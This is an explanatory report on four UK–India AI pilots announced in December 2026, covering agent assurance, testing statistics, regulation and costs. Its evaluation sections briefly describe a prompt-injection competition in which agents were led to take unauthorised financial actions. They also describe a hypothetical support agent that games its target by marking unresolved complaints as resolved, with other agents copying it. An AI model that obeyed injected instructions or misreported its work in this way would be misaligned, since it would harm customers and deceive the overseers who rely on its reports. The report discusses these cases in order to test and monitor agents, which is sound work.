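# The UK–India AI pilots of December 2026

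## What the UK government announced on 3 December 2026

The UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator is a scheme that pairs AI tools from British companies with Indian companies willing to try them. On 3 December 2026 the UK government named its four winners: Disseqt AI, Exception, Vortex IQ and Network Science. Each will test a product inside an Indian company, two of them at HCLTech, one at Infosys and one at CRED. The Cabinet Office's press release, *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), describes each trial in one sentence.

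| Supplier (UK) | Host (India) | What they will test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disseqt AI | CRED, a financial technology company | Ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents |
| Exception, based in Edinburgh | Infosys | AI agents for regulated sectors such as finance |
| Vortex IQ | HCLTech | A tool that tracks down revenue leakage: money a company has earned but fails to collect because of errors or gaps in its processes |
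| Network Science | HCLTech | An "enterprise brain" that connects more than 100 enterprise systems (the large programs that hold a company's records) to several AI models |

In each pair, a British supplier provides the tool and an Indian host tries it. The release writes "HCL Technology" in one line and "HLC Technology" in the next. Both mean HCLTech (short for HCL Technologies), since Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme* (2026) lists the hosts as Infosys, HCLTech and CRED.

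### Agents, pilots and IT services firms

Two of the four pilots concern AI agents, which contain a language model. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text and code in response to instructions. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. On its own, a language model only produces text, and a person has to read it and decide what to do with it.

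An AI agent is software that uses a language model and other programs to complete a task in a series of steps. After a user sets the task, the model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete or when the software reaches a limit that its developers set.

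When a bank customer writes in to change an address, an AI agent might read the message, open the customer's record, compare an identity document with it, enter the new address and send a confirmation. A mistake by the agent would leave the bank's records wrong, and the confirmation would still go out, whereas a chatbot's mistake would only put a wrong sentence on a screen. Companies that want to use agents therefore have a reason to pay for AI assurance, which means testing, monitoring and documenting an AI system to give others grounds for trusting it. Disseqt AI sells AI assurance products.

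A pilot is a limited trial of a tool in a company's real work, before any decision to buy or extend it. It is a harder test than a demonstration, where the supplier usually picks the examples. Twenty employees might use the tool on live records for three months, or it might run alongside the existing process on copied data, with nobody acting on its output. The Cabinet Office wrote that the hosts will try the tools in their "day-to-day work", which sounds more like the first arrangement, but gave no further detail.

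Infosys and HCLTech are IT services firms, which build and run computer systems and business processes for other companies. Such firms have become important to AI developers, who need someone to fit their models into clients' existing systems. *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (IANS, 2026), a news report on research by the brokerage UBS, describes how OpenAI took on partners including Accenture, Cognizant, Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys because businesses wanted more help adopting its coding assistant, Codex, than its own staff could provide. Infosys is also a partner of Anthropic. Exception will therefore bring its agents to a host that already works with two of the leading AI developers, so a trial there ought to compare Exception's product with what Infosys could put together without it.

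Having an IT services firm as host also makes it harder to tell who the user will be. Infosys could try Exception's agents on its own finances or on work it does for a bank. The phrase "day-to-day work" suggests the first. The description of the agents as suited to regulated sectors suggests the second, since Infosys is a technology company with banks among its clients. Exception would gain one customer if Infosys adopted the agents for itself, but could reach many more if Infosys offered them to its clients. The same uncertainty applies to both HCLTech pilots. CRED is a simpler case because it runs its own financial service.

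### The competition and its terms

The Cabinet Office says the accelerator matches "market-ready AI tools" from Britain with Indian companies prepared to use them. "Market-ready" ordinarily means that a supplier could sell the product today, so the scheme comes in late in a product's development, when the supplier mostly needs customers. However, the Cabinet Office gives no test of readiness in its release, and it also calls the tools "new" and "cutting-edge". A product can be on sale and have hardly any users, so each supplier's experience would need to be established case by case.

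The government chose the winners through what the Cabinet Office called a "Dragon's Den-style competition", after *Dragons' Den*, a BBC TV show in which entrepreneurs pitch to wealthy investors who decide on the spot whether to invest their own money. The British High Commission in New Delhi issued its own release in plainer language. webindia123's *UK AI Minister announces partnerships* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, drew on that release and mentioned only a competitive process. A pitch is a poor way to find out whether software works, though it is a reasonable way to find out whether a founder understands the customer and has a plausible business case. The pilots are presumably meant to test whether the software works.

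The two accounts differ on what won. The Cabinet Office calls the four pilots the "winning entries", while ANI reports that the judges selected four developers. The difference may be loose drafting, but it affects how much credit the accelerator can take. If suppliers and hosts entered as pairs, they had already found each other, and the accelerator can claim only what it added to a deal already under way. If the suppliers entered alone and the organisers then found them hosts, the scheme also made the introductions. The part of an outcome that would not have happened without a public scheme is called its additionality, and outsiders cannot estimate it here without knowing the order of events.

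It is also unclear when the competition took place. Eastern Eye reported the accelerator as newly launched on 3 December, but the competition already had winners, so it must have opened earlier.

The release also gives no budget, pilot length, number of applicants, judges' names or measure of success. It leaves out who runs the accelerator, who pays for the trials, how companies applied and what happens after a successful pilot. No other page with these facts had been found by 6 December. ANI reported that the pilots have the accelerator's support, which could mean a grant, officials' time or introductions.

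Other schemes of this kind have published such details. *Apply for Digital Twin Adoption Accelerator 2026* describes a British programme that pairs small and medium-sized companies with industrial partners to build and test digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects or processes. An innovation centre called Digital Catapult runs the nine-month programme, and successful projects receive up to £100,000 from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The British High Commission in India's *Exploring global growth opportunities for your healthtech innovation?* is an open call for the fourth edition of a UK–India accelerator that works in the opposite direction, helping Indian health technology companies enter the British market. It lists what participants get, including contact with potential customers and guidance on the National Health Service's rules and purchasing.

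The AI pilots will not necessarily follow either set of terms, but the terms show how much detail the government has not published. What it has published so far is compatible with both a nine-month trial with £100,000 in funding and a six-week trial with none, which would be very different tests of a product.

### Why the Cabinet Office made the announcement

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of other departments, published this news about companies selling software abroad because of a reorganisation in July 2026. Until then AI policy belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the pilots, had held a junior post since September 2025. The government then divided that department's functions among others. According to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026),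 the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also places responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Narayan also changed posts, and was promoted to Minister of State for AI on 20 July. A release published four days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), announced that he would attend Cabinet and lead a new AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser.

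His job, though, is split between the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (the new name for the business and trade department), according to his government profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. The profile lists AI innovation and "economy-wide adoption" under the business department, and only public sector adoption under the Cabinet Office. A scheme that places British products in private companies would seem to belong with the business department, yet the release was issued in the names of the Cabinet Office and Narayan alone. Those names are therefore weak evidence of whose budget, if anyone's, pays for the accelerator.

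### The minister's visit and the Youth Hackathon

Narayan announced the pilots at the start of a five-day visit to Delhi and Mumbai, where he was due to meet politicians, business leaders, academics and entrepreneurs. The main public event was the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi, where the Cabinet Office expected him to speak. Carnegie India, a think tank, holds the summit every year with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The tenth edition ran from 2 to 4 December. The four new company partnerships suited its theme, which Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) gives as the consolidation of partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains to reduce risk.

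The pilots were a small part of what Narayan had come to discuss. In an interview with ANI at the summit, published by webindia123 as *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026), he began with semiconductors, where he hoped to join British research to India's national chip programme. He then discussed AI adoption and AI security, and said he wanted the two countries to take a lead in shaping technical standards for AI among the G20 group of large economies. He mentioned the accelerator as a way to connect British entrepreneurs with Indian industrial partners. He picked out healthcare and financial services in Britain and public services in India for AI adoption. The pilots fit that list loosely, as two are linked to finance and none is hosted by an Indian public body.

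The interest in adoption dated back to at least February 2026, when Narayan was in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Eastern Eye's *UK and India can lead global AI adoption, says Kanishka Narayan* reported his argument that the next phase of growth would depend less on where companies invent the most advanced models than on where people use AI at scale. That same month, the High Commission held a reception in Delhi at which British and Indian AI companies pitched their products, as the government described in *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026). An accelerator for finished products fits the minister's argument, although the December announcement does not link the competition to the reception.

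The UK government also announced the UK–India Youth Hackathon, a short competition in which teams of British and Indian students will build working AI tools for industry. The winners will receive cash prizes, mentoring and internships. Applications open in the new year. The British and Indian governments launched the hackathon jointly with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media company. The release does not mention the Indian government helping to launch the accelerator. The Cabinet Office presented both schemes as strengthening a partnership centred on the UK–India Technology Security Initiative, an agreement between the two governments on critical technologies.

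Narayan said the pilots would help companies introduce AI "in the right way", benefiting workers and business growth. The Cabinet Office added that the tools could help with "everything from cutting costs to increasing productivity". Neither specified whether the workers and businesses were British, Indian or both.

The release and ANI's two reports quote the minister but nobody from the seven companies. By 6 December, with the visit still under way, no supplier or host was known to have made a statement about its pilot, though a post on a small company's website could easily have been missed. So far, nearly everything public about what the hosts will test comes from the four sentences in the Cabinet Office's release.

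## Disseqt AI and CRED: testing and monitoring AI agents

CRED runs an Indian app for paying bills and borrowing money. Kunal Shah founded the company in Bengaluru in 2018. It began by rewarding members, who must have good credit scores, for paying their credit card bills through the app. CRED later added everyday payments and loans, with many of the loans coming from partner banks and other lenders. Members therefore ask CRED about missing payments and debts, and a wrong answer can cost them a late fee.

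CRED already uses AI in at least two ways. OpenAI has published an account of Cleo, CRED's customer support assistant, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that CRED's programmers were using its coding tool, Claude Code. The Cabinet Office did not name the agents the pilot will cover. A support agent seems most likely, but that is a guess.

Disseqt AI sells software for testing AI agents before release and monitoring them afterwards. The Cabinet Office counts it among four UK developers, but other sources place it elsewhere. *Browne Jacobson advises Disseqt AI on $8m raise*, published in Irish Legal News a week before the pilots were announced, describes it as a Dublin company expanding into the UK. *Disseqt AI, HCLTech and Microsoft Unite to Guide Financial Services Institutions*, a 2025 release on University College Dublin's website, put its headquarters in San Francisco and its operations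 in Ireland and India. Autocar Professional's *Disseqt AI Partners with Tata Technologies and Infosys for Agentic AI Solutions* lists Bangalore, San Francisco and Dublin.

The government used the name "Disseqt AI Ltd", but this does not show that the company is British, since Irish companies use "Ltd" too. An entry in the UK company register would show that Disseqt has a British legal entity, but a foreign company can set one up quickly without moving any staff. Disseqt is probably best described as an Irish start-up with Indian and American offices that is now moving into Britain.

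This affects how much the accelerator can have added. Enterprise Ireland, the Irish government's agency for exporters, has already invested in Disseqt. It also co-hosted the California event in March 2026 where the company pitched to American investors (Engineers Ireland, *Irish Tech Summit 2026*, 2026). Disseqt had also announced joint work with Infosys and HCLTech, the accelerator's two other hosts. The company therefore had little need for the British government to introduce it to Indian businesses, though it may have needed an introduction to CRED.

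Disseqt AI is a small company founded by Apoorva Kumar, Manish Atri and Cyril Treacy, who came from Microsoft, Salesforce and the networking company Cradlepoint. In November 2026 it raised $8 million from investors led by Gresham House Ventures. It would benefit considerably from having a well-known financial company as a customer.

### Testing an agent before release

Suppose a payments company wants an agent to help members who have paid a card bill but still see it as unpaid. The company first writes down what the agent may and may not do. It may look up the member's payment, explain its status, open a query with the bank and refund a failed payment up to a fixed amount. It may not discuss another member's account or promise a refund that nobody has approved. Where possible, the surrounding software should enforce these rules. If the payment system rejects any refund above the limit, the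 agent can't issue one even if someone persuades it to try.

Testers then simulate customers, usually by giving a second language model a short description of a member and their problem and having it play that person. One simulated member gives the wrong payment reference, another switches between Hindi and English, and another has two cards and doesn't say which. The testers also play people who want the agent to break its rules, which the industry calls red teaming. The tests run on a copy of the company's systems, so no real money moves.

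Each run then needs a score. Ordinary code can check some results exactly, such as whether the refund went to the right account. A person or another language model has to judge others, such as whether the agent explained a delay accurately.

The company should set the threshold for release before seeing the scores, since it is easy to find reasons why 93% is good enough once the agent has scored 93%. The threshold should also depend on how much harm a failure would cause. A company might accept a clumsy explanation in one conversation out of twenty, but reject an agent that discloses another member's data in even one run.

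### What 300 clean runs prove

"No failures in any run" sounds like a strict standard, but its strength depends on the number of runs. Suppose that an agent fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a statistician sets this chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

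(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 300 runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The tester can therefore claim at most, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than about 1% of conversations.

A limit of 1% means up to 10,000 failures in a million customer conversations. The true number could be zero, but the test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails several thousand times. To bring the limit down to 100 failures in a million, the company would need 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

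The calculation also relies on assumptions that favour the tester. If the 300 runs consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, they may be little more informative than 30 runs, for which the limit is 10%. If the scoring method misses half of all failures, the limit doubles. And if the developers fix the agent after a failure and repeat the same tests, a second round without failures partly measures how well they fixed those particular cases.

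The most serious assumption is that the simulated customers resemble the real ones. A language model playing an angry customer tends to write clear, complete sentences and stay on the subject. Real people send half a message, attach a blurred screenshot, or come back two days later and ask about something else. More simulated runs reduce the uncertainty about simulated customers, but no number of them would correct for customers or behaviour that nobody thought to include in the tests.

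### Monitoring after release

While an agent is at work, the monitoring software first logs each conversation: what the member wrote, what the agent looked up, which actions it took and when a person stepped in. The accounting firm Deloitte, in *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem*, treats such records as part of the evidence for assurance and suggests that they show why a system acted as well as what it did. The claim that they show why is optimistic. A log can include the reasoning that a model wrote down before acting, but that text does not always accurately describe what produced the action.

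The logs can reveal drift, a change in an agent's behaviour or in the requests it receives. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a week and normally passes 5% of them to staff, chance alone would move that figure by about 0.2 percentage points in a typical week, so a jump to 6% almost certainly has another cause. The model's developer may have updated it, or a bank may have changed its payment messages. The software can only flag the change, so someone has to investigate the cause.

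It can also send doubtful cases to a person before the agent acts, but this is expensive. If the agent refers 2% of a million conversations, and each takes five minutes, staff will spend nearly 1,700 hours on them, about a year's work for one employee. A company that has too many cases referred will pay for more staff or, more likely, its existing staff will get tired and approve everything.

*Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control* (Blake, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that Disseqt's product tests agents for weaknesses such as the exposure of confidential data, then continuously checks live agents against the client's policies. Neither the article nor the company's announcements explain how the product determines that an agent has broken a policy.

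### Language models as graders

Companies commonly use a language model to grade conversations when there are too many for people to read. There is decent evidence that this works for broad judgements. Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that the strongest model of the time agreed with people about which of two answers was better in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model graders favoured longer answers and were influenced by the order in which the answers appeared. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models tended to favour their own text.

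Today's models are much better, and some of these biases are easy to reduce, for example by swapping the order of the answers. But a grader from the same model family as the agent may make the same mistakes, such as misapplying a refund rule, and so fail to catch them. A grader that sees only the conversation also cannot verify a statement such as "I have refunded your payment", so the software has to check the payment record.

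The usual remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same conversations and compare their grades with the model's. The sample has to include conversations that the model passed, because reviewing only the ones it flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the problems it missed.

### Evidence from large tests of agents

Public tests suggest that agents still need this sort of checking. In the largest test of security, Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues ran a competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic settings (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Participants used prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in what an agent reads). More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts led an agent to break its rules, for instance by taking an unauthorised financial action.

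That is a success rate of only about 3%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The researchers found much the same, with nearly all the agents breaking most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. They tested models from early 2025 against skilled people competing for prizes, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary use at CRED. The figures do mean that a payments company should measure how many attempts an agent withstands, not just the share of attacks that fail.

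*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) assessed 14 models on two sets of tasks. Besides each agent's average score, it measured whether the agent gave the same result when it repeated a task and whether it coped with small changes in wording. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models have come out since, but the distinction between capability and reliability is still useful to a host. An agent that handles nine out of ten refunds correctly is easier to manage if it always fails on the same kind of refund than if it fails at random. Small errors can also accumulate when a task has many steps.

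Testing one agent at a time could also miss reward hacking that spreads between agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a support agent might mark unresolved complaints as resolved to meet a target. A second agent that can see this work might do the same, even if it would rarely cheat alone.

A support agent that works alone has no teammates to copy. But a company that passes work between several agents could find almost no cheating when it tests each one separately, and still have a good deal of it once they work together. It would need to test the agents as a group and use the monitoring software to check outcomes that the agents do not report themselves, such as whether the member complained again the next week.

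### Disseqt's figures about its own product

Disseqt has published several figures, all of them its own claims. The one closest to the CRED pilot concerns a global sports league's agent. Disseqt reported that it had raised the agent's share of safe responses from 80% to 99% in tests of safety, bias and privacy. The figure appears in *SVV investment in AI governance platform*, a notice from Mindflair, which has a stake in one of Disseqt's investors.

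If accurate, the drop in unsafe responses from one in five to one in a hundred is a large improvement. If the tests resembled real use, that would still leave 10,000 unsafe responses in a million. The tests may have been much harder than real use, in which case the rate in real use would be lower. The claim is difficult to interpret without knowing the number of tests, the definition of "safe", and whether the final score came from new tests rather than those used to improve the agent.

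Engineers Ireland also reports that Disseqt's system covers more than 84 techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, "with greater than 95% precision". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It does not account for missed attacks, so a detector that caught only one attack in ten but raised no false alarms would have 100% precision.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages has a precision of 95% in a test where half the messages are attacks. In a million real messages containing 1,000 attacks, the same detector would catch 950 of them but also flag 49,950 harmless messages, so its precision would fall below 2%. Disseqt's detector may raise far fewer false alarms, but CRED can only find out by running it on CRED's own traffic.

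The claims about savings do not match. In a release published by UCD, Disseqt promised costs up to 80% lower and a 40% gain in testing productivity, while Autocar Professional reported a 70% cut in costs and productivity gains of up to 80%. The figures may refer to different things, since one set covers operations as well as testing. Neither set has a baseline, so the figures are of little use in predicting what CRED would save.

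### The Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI framework

Financial companies in India also have regulatory reasons to want assurance. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published its Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. It contains seven principles and 26 recommendations. The principles include fairness, accountability and putting people first, meaning that a person should be able to overrule an AI system.

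Several of the recommendations describe the kind of work that Disseqt sells. The committee wanted each financial firm to have a board-approved AI policy and keep a list of the AI systems it uses. It recommended that firms test those systems against attack, monitor them, tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and give customers a way to complain. It also wanted firms to report AI incidents to the regulator, and favoured leniency towards those that do so promptly and in good faith. It proposed internal audits, with independent outside audits for high-risk or complex systems.

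The committee had evidence that firms fell some way short of this. In a Reserve Bank survey of 612 institutions, about a fifth were using or developing AI. Of those, only about a fifth monitored their systems for drift, and about one in seven tracked performance in real time.

The FREE-AI framework is a set of recommendations, each of which binds firms only once the Reserve Bank puts it into a formal direction. But the Reserve Bank's directions on digital lending already hold lenders responsible for the conduct of the apps that bring them borrowers, so CRED's partner lenders have a reason to ask how its agents behave even if the recommendations never become binding.

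### Whether a paid assurer can be independent

If CRED shows Disseqt's results to a lender or a regulator, they may reasonably ask how far to trust a company that CRED pays, since an assurer that reports too many problems might lose the customer. Blake describes Disseqt as independent of the companies that make the models. That independence is useful because a developer has an interest in its own model looking safe, but it doesn't make Disseqt less dependent on its client. Irish Legal News reports that Disseqt's individual investors include senior people from OpenAI, although a personal investment gives OpenAI itself no control.

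The standard reply is that companies also pay for the audits of their own accounts, and investors still rely on those audits. But payment by the client is a known problem, so the profession has added protections. Auditors may not audit their own work, public bodies inspect them, and larger Indian companies must change their audit firm after at most ten years. International standards similarly bar certification bodies from certifying a management system on which they have recently advised.

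Disseqt would have trouble meeting that last rule if it acted as an outside auditor, because in the sports league case it reported that it had both improved the agent and measured the improvement.

An experiment in Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the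 factories then polluted less.

Pollution audits were a legal formality that many factories wanted to get through cheaply, whereas CRED presumably wants to know if its agents are leaking data. The objection to a paid supplier therefore has little force when CRED is looking for faults for its own use. It becomes a good objection when CRED uses the results to reassure someone else, because a lender or the Reserve Bank would want to choose the auditor itself, or at least have the right to repeat some of the tests.

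The pilot has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because Disseqt wants CRED to buy the product. To address this, CRED could have its own staff plant known faults in copies of its agents, without telling Disseqt what or where they are. If they planted 200 and Disseqt's software found 160, CRED would know that the software catches about 80% of such faults, give or take six percentage points. CRED should also run its existing checks on the same agents, since the product is only worth buying for the faults those checks miss. It should count the false alarms and the hours staff spend on them too.

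## Exception and Infosys: AI agents for regulated industries

Exception is a digital services company in Edinburgh, founded in 2002. For most of its history it built software and ran IT projects for other organisations. In 2020 it listed its main services as software development, cloud computing, project delivery and consulting, for clients in finance, government and commerce. It now calls itself "Scotland's leading AI delivery partner".

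The change may be smaller than it sounds, because connecting an AI agent to a bank's records and other software draws on the company's two decades of experience with IT projects. It is less clear how much of that experience was in finance. Clutch's *Exception*, an entry in a directory of business service providers, lists energy, the public sector and critical infrastructure as regulated sectors the company knows well, but not finance.

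The same entry gives Exception's workforce as 250 to 999 but lists only one location, Edinburgh, with 50 to 75 employees. The lower figure is more plausible. In Digital Marketplace's *AI Strategic Consulting*, an entry in the British government's catalogue for public buyers, Exception calls itself an SME, which usually means it has fewer than 250 employees.

Infosys is several thousand times larger than Exception. The company, founded in 1981 and based in Bengaluru, had 332,542 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

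The Cabinet Office gave no product name, task or underlying model for the agents. Compare the Cloud, another directory, lists Exception mainly under contact centre technology and includes AI agent development among its services. The agents might therefore answer a bank's customers, or they might handle internal paperwork, since Exception also sells office process automation.

### An identity check, step by step

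When a small company applies to a British bank for an account, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require the bank to identify the company and its owners, and to verify this information using reliable, independent sources. Much of this work is reading and comparing documents, which AI agents are well suited to do.

The agent first gathers documents by looking up the company in the official register and asking the applicant for anything missing, such as a director's passport. A language model then extracts names, dates of birth, addresses and shareholdings. The surrounding software should store each fact with the page it came from, so a person can check it in a few seconds.

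The next step is to apply the rules, which require the bank to identify anyone who ultimately owns or controls more than 25% of the company. Suppose one document shows a shareholder with 20%, and another shows that she also owns all of a second company, which holds a further 10%. She has 30% in total, so the bank must verify her identity. A language model is useful for finding those two facts in the documents, but ordinary code is better for adding the percentages and comparing the total with 25%, because it gives the same answer every time.

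The agent also searches lists of sanctioned people and people in prominent public positions. It then drafts a decision, with reasons, to accept the company, refuse it or refer it to a specialist. An employee approves or changes the draft, and the software records what happened.

If one of the owners is a senior politician, the law requires someone in the bank's senior management to approve the relationship. The agent can prepare the file but cannot give that approval. The bank must also keep the documents and information from its checks for five years after the relationship ends. The regulations do not mention recording which version of a model read the passport, but a bank without that record would have trouble finding the other customers affected if that version turned out to misread dates.

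Since April 2026, a bank that closes an account opened under a new contract must normally give the customer 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions for suspected crime. Under data protection law, a firm that makes a significant decision about an individual, such as a sole trader, without meaningful human involvement must tell them about it, let them contest it and provide a human review if they ask. Having an employee approve 200 files an hour may not count as meaningful involvement.

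Sometimes the bank must withhold its reasons from the customer. Employees who suspect money laundering must report it internally, and they may commit a crime if they tell the customer. An agent that explained these suspicions in a letter to the customer could put the bank in serious trouble. It would need to write a full explanation for the file and a much more limited one for the customer, and keep the two separate.

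### The Financial Conduct Authority's approach

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of British financial firms, including their controls against money laundering. In September 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

Under those rules, named senior managers are personally responsible for their parts of a firm, and the FCA can penalise them if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A firm that outsources work remains responsible for it. If Infosys used Exception's agents in India to check a British bank's customers, the bank would still answer to the FCA for a mistake. The bank would therefore want the right to inspect both companies' records, and Exception may not have dealt with such a request from a client's client before.

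Existing rules do not go out of date whenever a developer releases a new model, but relying on them leaves managers to work out what "reasonable steps" means for software whose mistakes are hard to predict. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for this in January 2026 and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and managers' accountability by the end of the year.

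The FCA sees some uses of agents as a new problem. In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, Jessica Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data officer, argued that agentic commerce would demand "a fundamentally new approach", and announced more practical support for firms through the FCA's AI Lab. In agentic commerce, agents take part in financial decisions and transactions. An agent that prepares files for a bank's own staff fits more easily into the existing rules, because an employee still makes the decision.

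If Infosys tries the agents on work for an Indian lender, the Reserve Bank of India's rules would matter instead, along with the FREE-AI recommendations that concern CRED.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

An identity check can easily involve 20 steps. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is *r*ⁿ:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

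An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore completes only about 82% of cases without a mistake, so about 1,800 of every 10,000 cases would contain at least one. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% reduces that number to about 200. This improvement would be almost impossible to notice in a demonstration, but it decides whether the process is usable.

Checking can produce the same improvement without a better model. Suppose the software checks every step, and the checks catch a proportion *c* of the mistakes, which the agent or an employee then repairs. The reliability of each step becomes

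1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

With *r* at 99% and *c* at 90%, this comes to 99.9%, so the share of cases without an uncorrected mistake rises from 82% to 98%.

Code can easily confirm that the shareholdings add up to 100%, or that the date of birth on the form matches the passport, but no simple check can establish whether a customer's explanation of where the money came from is believable. If three of the 20 steps have no check, about 95% of cases are clean.

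Checks also raise false alarms. If they catch 90% of mistakes but also wrongly flag 5% of correct steps, about 70% of cases will have at least one flagged step. An employee would then have to open most of the files, even though the agent made no mistake in most of them.

Assuming that mistakes are independent can make the agent look worse than it is, because real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases, such as a company with owners in four countries. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 90% of cases and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the rest. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but about 91% of cases are free of mistakes. If the bank could recognise the difficult cases in advance, it could send them straight to its staff.

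### Test results in finance and office work

Public tests of agents on office work give very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, including several in finance. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model matched or beat the expert in 83% of comparisons.

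Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, published a tougher test called *APEX-Agents* in January 2026. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. The agent has to find what it needs among the files and programs of a simulated office, and it passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. The best agent passed 24% of tasks on the first attempt.

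GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval but passed fewer than 24% of tasks on APEX-Agents, so the gap between the two tests is not mainly due to newer models. GDPval gives the model the relevant files, and a judge may prefer the model's work even if it contains a flaw. An identity check is closer to APEX-Agents, because a neat file that omits one owner is still a failure.

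*τ-Knowledge* (2026), by researchers at the customer service company Sierra and elsewhere, tests agents on work closer to banking. The agents serve simulated customers of a financial company, consult about 700 internal documents and change account records. The best agent completed only about a quarter of the tasks, and fewer when it had to succeed repeatedly.

These results are from early 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. As recently as September 2025, the best score on GDPval was 48%. A current model would presumably do much better on all three tests. Exception's agents may also have an easier job, because a company that automates one process can write its rules in code and design a check for each step. The tests are most useful to Infosys as a model for its own trial, in which the agent should have to find the documents itself and a file should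 pass only if everything important in it is right.

### Whether agents could "dramatically cut operating costs"

The Cabinet Office wrote that Exception's agents "could dramatically cut operating costs". They would mainly reduce the time staff spend reading documents, copying facts and chasing customers for missing papers. But the bank would have to pay for the software, for connecting it to existing systems, for reviewing its work and for the mistakes nobody catches.

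An invented example shows how these costs interact. Suppose an employee costs £30 an hour and takes an hour to do each identity check. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time does the work instead, and an employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each file. The reviewer finds 80% of the faulty files and redoes them from scratch.

| Per case | Staff only | Agent and reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
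| Staff time for the check | £30.00 | None |
| Software and computing | None | £2.00 |
| Review | None | £7.50 |
| Redoing faulty files | None | £4.37 |
| Total | £30.00 | £13.87 |
| Files with a mistake that nobody catches | 2% (assumed) | 3.6% |

The cost falls by more than half, but the agent also leaves more mistakes, and each of them costs something in complaints, compensation or penalties. If a missed mistake costs £100 on average, the extra mistakes barely reduce the saving. If it costs more than about £980, the agent is the more expensive option.

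With 99.9% reliability per step, the cost falls to about £10 and only 0.4% of files contain a missed mistake, so the agent is better on both cost and missed mistakes. But if the reviewer needs 45 minutes instead of 15, the cost at 99% reliability rises to nearly £29, and the saving almost disappears. Most of the saving comes from having the reviewer do less, which is also what a regulator is most likely to question.

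Studies of real workplaces have mostly found smaller savings. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most. If pay stayed the same, the labour cost of each solved problem would fall by about 13%.

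*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) linked the use of AI at small and medium-sized firms to closing the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. This doesn't mean the firms saved 7.5 days' labour, because accounts spend much of the month waiting for someone to work on them.

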